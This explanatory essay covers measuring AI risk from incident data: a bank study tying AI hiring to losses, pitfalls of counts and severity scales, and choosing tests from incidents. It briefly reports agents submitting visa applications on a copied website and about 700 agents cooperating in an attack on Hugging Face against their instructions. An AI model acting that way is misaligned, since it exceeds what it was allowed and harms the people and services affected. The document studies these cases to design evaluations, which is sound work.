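Loss data that is too thin to forecast a once-in-a-thousand-years loss can still be good enough to compare banks. McLemore and Mihov examined whether banks that invest more in AI have higher operational losses. They used 259,408 losses from 2010 to 2018 that 36 large US bank holding companies (companies that own banks) reported confidentially to the Federal Reserve. These companies held about 82% of the industry's assets. Because the companies had different reporting thresholds, McLemore and Mihov discarded every loss below $20,000, the highest threshold any of them used.

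The study measured AI investment by the share of each bank's employees whose résumés showed AI skills, and compared this share with the following year's losses per dollar of assets, adjusting for size, growth, profitability and several other differences. When the share was one standard deviation higher, quarterly losses were 24% higher. For the median bank, with $174 billion in assets, that is about $12 million more per quarter. Banks with more AI staff also had more very large losses.

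Every bank used the same seven event types, so McLemore and Mihov could repeat the analysis for each. Their estimates for the seven types add up to the overall one, which makes it possible to work out how much each type contributed:

| Event type | Share of the overall link | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Clients, products and business practices | 35% | Yes, at the 5% level |
| External fraud | 25% | Yes, at the 1% level |
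| Execution, delivery and process management | 22% | No |
| Internal fraud | 18% | No |
| Business disruption and system failures | 1% | Only at the 10% level |
| Employment practices and physical damage | About −1% | No |

McLemore and Mihov name client failures, external fraud and system failures as the drivers of the link between AI and bank losses. But system failures account for only 1% of that link, while execution errors and internal fraud together account for 40%. The estimates for these last two are too uncertain to rule out chance, but this does not show that AI has no effect on them.

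The link could also run the other way, if banks hired AI staff because their losses were high. To address this, McLemore and Mihov looked at where each bank's science and engineering staff had studied as of 2010. Universities already strong in AI research later produced more AI graduates, so banks with ties to them could hire AI staff more easily. When the researchers used only the part of AI hiring that these ties predicted, the estimated effect was about twice as large.

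This method works only if the ties affected losses solely through AI hiring. The result held when McLemore and Mihov adjusted for the universities' strength in other areas of computer science, local labour markets and earlier losses. But no adjustment can rule out every other difference. For example, banks that recruited from these universities may also have sold more complicated products.

The timing partly supports a causal interpretation. Losses rose about a year after a bank increased its share of AI staff, with no significant effect later, which suggests that banks had trouble introducing the technology and then adapted. McLemore and Mihov found no significant rise beforehand and concluded that losses did not cause the hiring. But their estimate for the year before the hiring is imprecise and nearly half as large as the main effect, so losses may already have been rising.

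Better detection could explain part of the result. A bank with more AI staff may discover frauds it would otherwise have missed, which raises its recorded losses but not its actual ones. This explanation is less plausible for large fines, since no bank overlooks those. The study also does not show whether AI was involved in any particular loss, and its data end in 2018, before banks had today's chatbots and agents.

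Even with these limits, nobody could do a similar study of AI developers with the current incident databases. If 30 developers reported incidents under the same event types for several years, and also reported how much access they gave their agents, a researcher could test whether wider access led to more intrusions, more accidental deletions or neither. The researcher would not need to know what caused each incident.

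### When the count doubles and the rate falls

A rising number of AI incidents is often the first evidence people cite for rising risk. The number depends on three things:

recorded incidents = amount of use × harmful events per unit of use × share of events recorded

Suppose a database records 100 incidents with a certain kind of chatbot in 2025 and 200 in 2026, while use grows from 50 million to 200 million hours:

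| | 2025 | 2026, if the press is equally attentive | 2026, if the press is twice as attentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded incidents | 100 | 200 | 200 |
| Share of events recorded | 10% | 10% | 20% |
| Harmful events | 1,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Hours of use | 50 million | 200 million | 200 million |
| Events per million hours | 20 | 10 | 5 |

The count doubles in both versions of 2026, but the rate falls by half in one and by three quarters in the other. If use had stayed at 50 million hours and the press had not changed, the same count would mean the rate had doubled. Someone who sees only the counts of 100 and 200 cannot tell which of these happened.

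Changes in how incidents are collected affect incident counts in the same way as changes in press attention. AIID depends so heavily on one editor that fewer incidents could be recorded if that editor took a long holiday, making AI safety appear to improve. OpenAI's search of its old logs made safety appear to worsen.

The rate of harm per hour of use can fall while the number of people harmed rises. Suppose a chatbot harms 2,000 people in 2026, up from 1,000, but its hours of use more than double and the press reports the same share of cases. Someone choosing a chatbot should care about the rate, while a health service estimating how many patients to expect should care about the number of people harmed.

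The most direct way to measure a rate is to check a random sample of uses instead of waiting for reports. Each year, a health service could compare 2,000 AI-written notes with recordings of the appointments and count the false statements. It would know the denominator, and journalists' interest in AI would not affect the result. The method would not work for rare disasters, since a sample of 2,000 would almost never contain one, but it would suit the routine errors that news-based databases miss.

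### Five levels instead of euros

Banks can add their losses together because ten losses of €10,000 cost as much as one of €100,000. The five levels in MIT's tracker, from negligible to catastrophic, only rank harms by severity. A level 4 harm is worse than a level 2 harm, but we can't tell from the scale whether it is twice or a thousand times as bad.

Averages of such levels can therefore be very misleading. Imagine two databases with 100 incidents each. In the first, every incident is at level 2. In the second, 75 are at level 1 and 25 are at level 5:

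| | First database | Second database |
|---|---|---|
| Average, counting the levels as 1 to 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Average, if each level is ten times as bad as the one below | 10 | 2,501 |

The two look equally harmful on one set of numbers and very different on the other. Publishing the number of incidents at each level avoids this problem, because readers can then see the 25 catastrophes.

A severity scale with an open-ended top level doesn't show how much the worst incidents differ in size. If the 2001 banking survey had used "more than €1 million" as its highest level, all 284 losses above that amount would have been in the same category, although the largest were between €50 million and €100 million. Similarly, an AI severity scale could class both an accident that kills ten people and one that kills ten thousand as "catastrophic".

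Comparing different kinds of harm is even harder. People can reasonably disagree about whether a night in jail after a false face match is worse than a broken wrist or the theft of €5,000, and a single scale would hide that disagreement in its definition of "level 3". MIT partly avoids this by rating each of its thirteen kinds of harm separately. But anyone who then ranks incidents by their highest rating has to assume that a privacy violation and an injury at the same level are equally severe.

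Financial losses don't reliably measure how badly someone was treated. A bank records a discrimination case as the amount it pays, which may depend on the employee's salary and the country's courts. The same treatment can therefore be recorded as a loss of €20,000 for one employee and €400,000 for another.

Some harms don't fit on any scale for single incidents. MIT's ratings leave out diffuse harms, such as the loss of jobs to AI, because they build up over many events. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, similarly expect databases of single events to miss a gradual loss of creativity or critical thinking. Employment statistics and repeated surveys would be better ways to track such harms.

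Severity ratings can also mix actual harm with possible harm. Li and colleagues discuss a chatbot that persuaded its user to have a dog put down. They could not tell whether this had been the wrong decision for the dog, so they assumed the worst case, as they did whenever reports left the harm unclear. This is a reasonable way to find possible harms, but it means their totals do not measure the harm done.

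An AI database could keep the levels for searching and record the facts behind them in separate fields for deaths, days in custody, money lost and people affected. Researchers could then add up each kind of harm without deciding how many euros a day in custody is worth. Many of the fields would be blank, but leaving them blank is more honest than guessing a level.

### Finding failures and choosing tests

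Incident data are most useful for questions that don't require a complete record. For example, one well-documented case is enough to show that a kind of failure can happen. Li and colleagues used 499 incidents with generative AI to build a list of 14 failure modes, or ways a system, its makers or its users can cause harm. They started from an earlier list of engineering failures and added several kinds of misuse because so many of the incidents involved misuse.

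Li and colleagues also found that most of the incidents harmed people other than the user. An earlier analysis they cite, of 639 AI incidents, found the reverse. They warn that their sample probably doesn't represent how often each harm occurs, so the exact proportions matter little. But a company that tests only whether its image generator upsets the person using it will miss harm to people whose faces appear in fake nude pictures.

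Incidents can also help developers choose what to test. As Sidhu and colleagues point out, tests before release cover failures people anticipated, but systems in use can fail in other ways. To test for a repeat of the 20 visa applications, evaluators could ask an agent to fill in a practice form, stop the form from loading, and leave a convincing copy of the live website within reach. If the agent submitted an application on the copy in 30 of 1,000 runs, they would have a failure rate of 3%, which the original incident could not provide.

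That rate would apply only to the test. An agent may behave differently if it recognises the website as a copy, and a developer may train it to handle this particular form without making it more careful elsewhere. Evaluators should therefore vary the setting, for example by replacing the visa form with a bank transfer or a hospital booking. They should also choose tests by how much damage a failure could do rather than how often it is reported, because frequent reports may only reflect what journalists like to cover.

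The worst known case can help determine how demanding a test should be. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, so a test of whether agents cooperate against their instructions should include more than two or three. But 700 is only the largest number seen so far, and a later attack could involve more. Ames and colleagues similarly note that each new rogue trader case shows how large the risk has been, and that the next one may be larger.

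Researchers can use incident data to check whether predicted harms occur. A documented case confirms the harm is possible. If no case turns up, the prediction may be wrong, but safeguards may also have worked, the harm may need more capable systems, or nobody may have looked in the right place. Forecasters who expect AI agents to disrupt a power grid by 2028 should say in advance which outage reports to search and what evidence of AI involvement would count. If investigators search those reports thoroughly and find nothing, the forecasters have good reason to lower their probability estimate.
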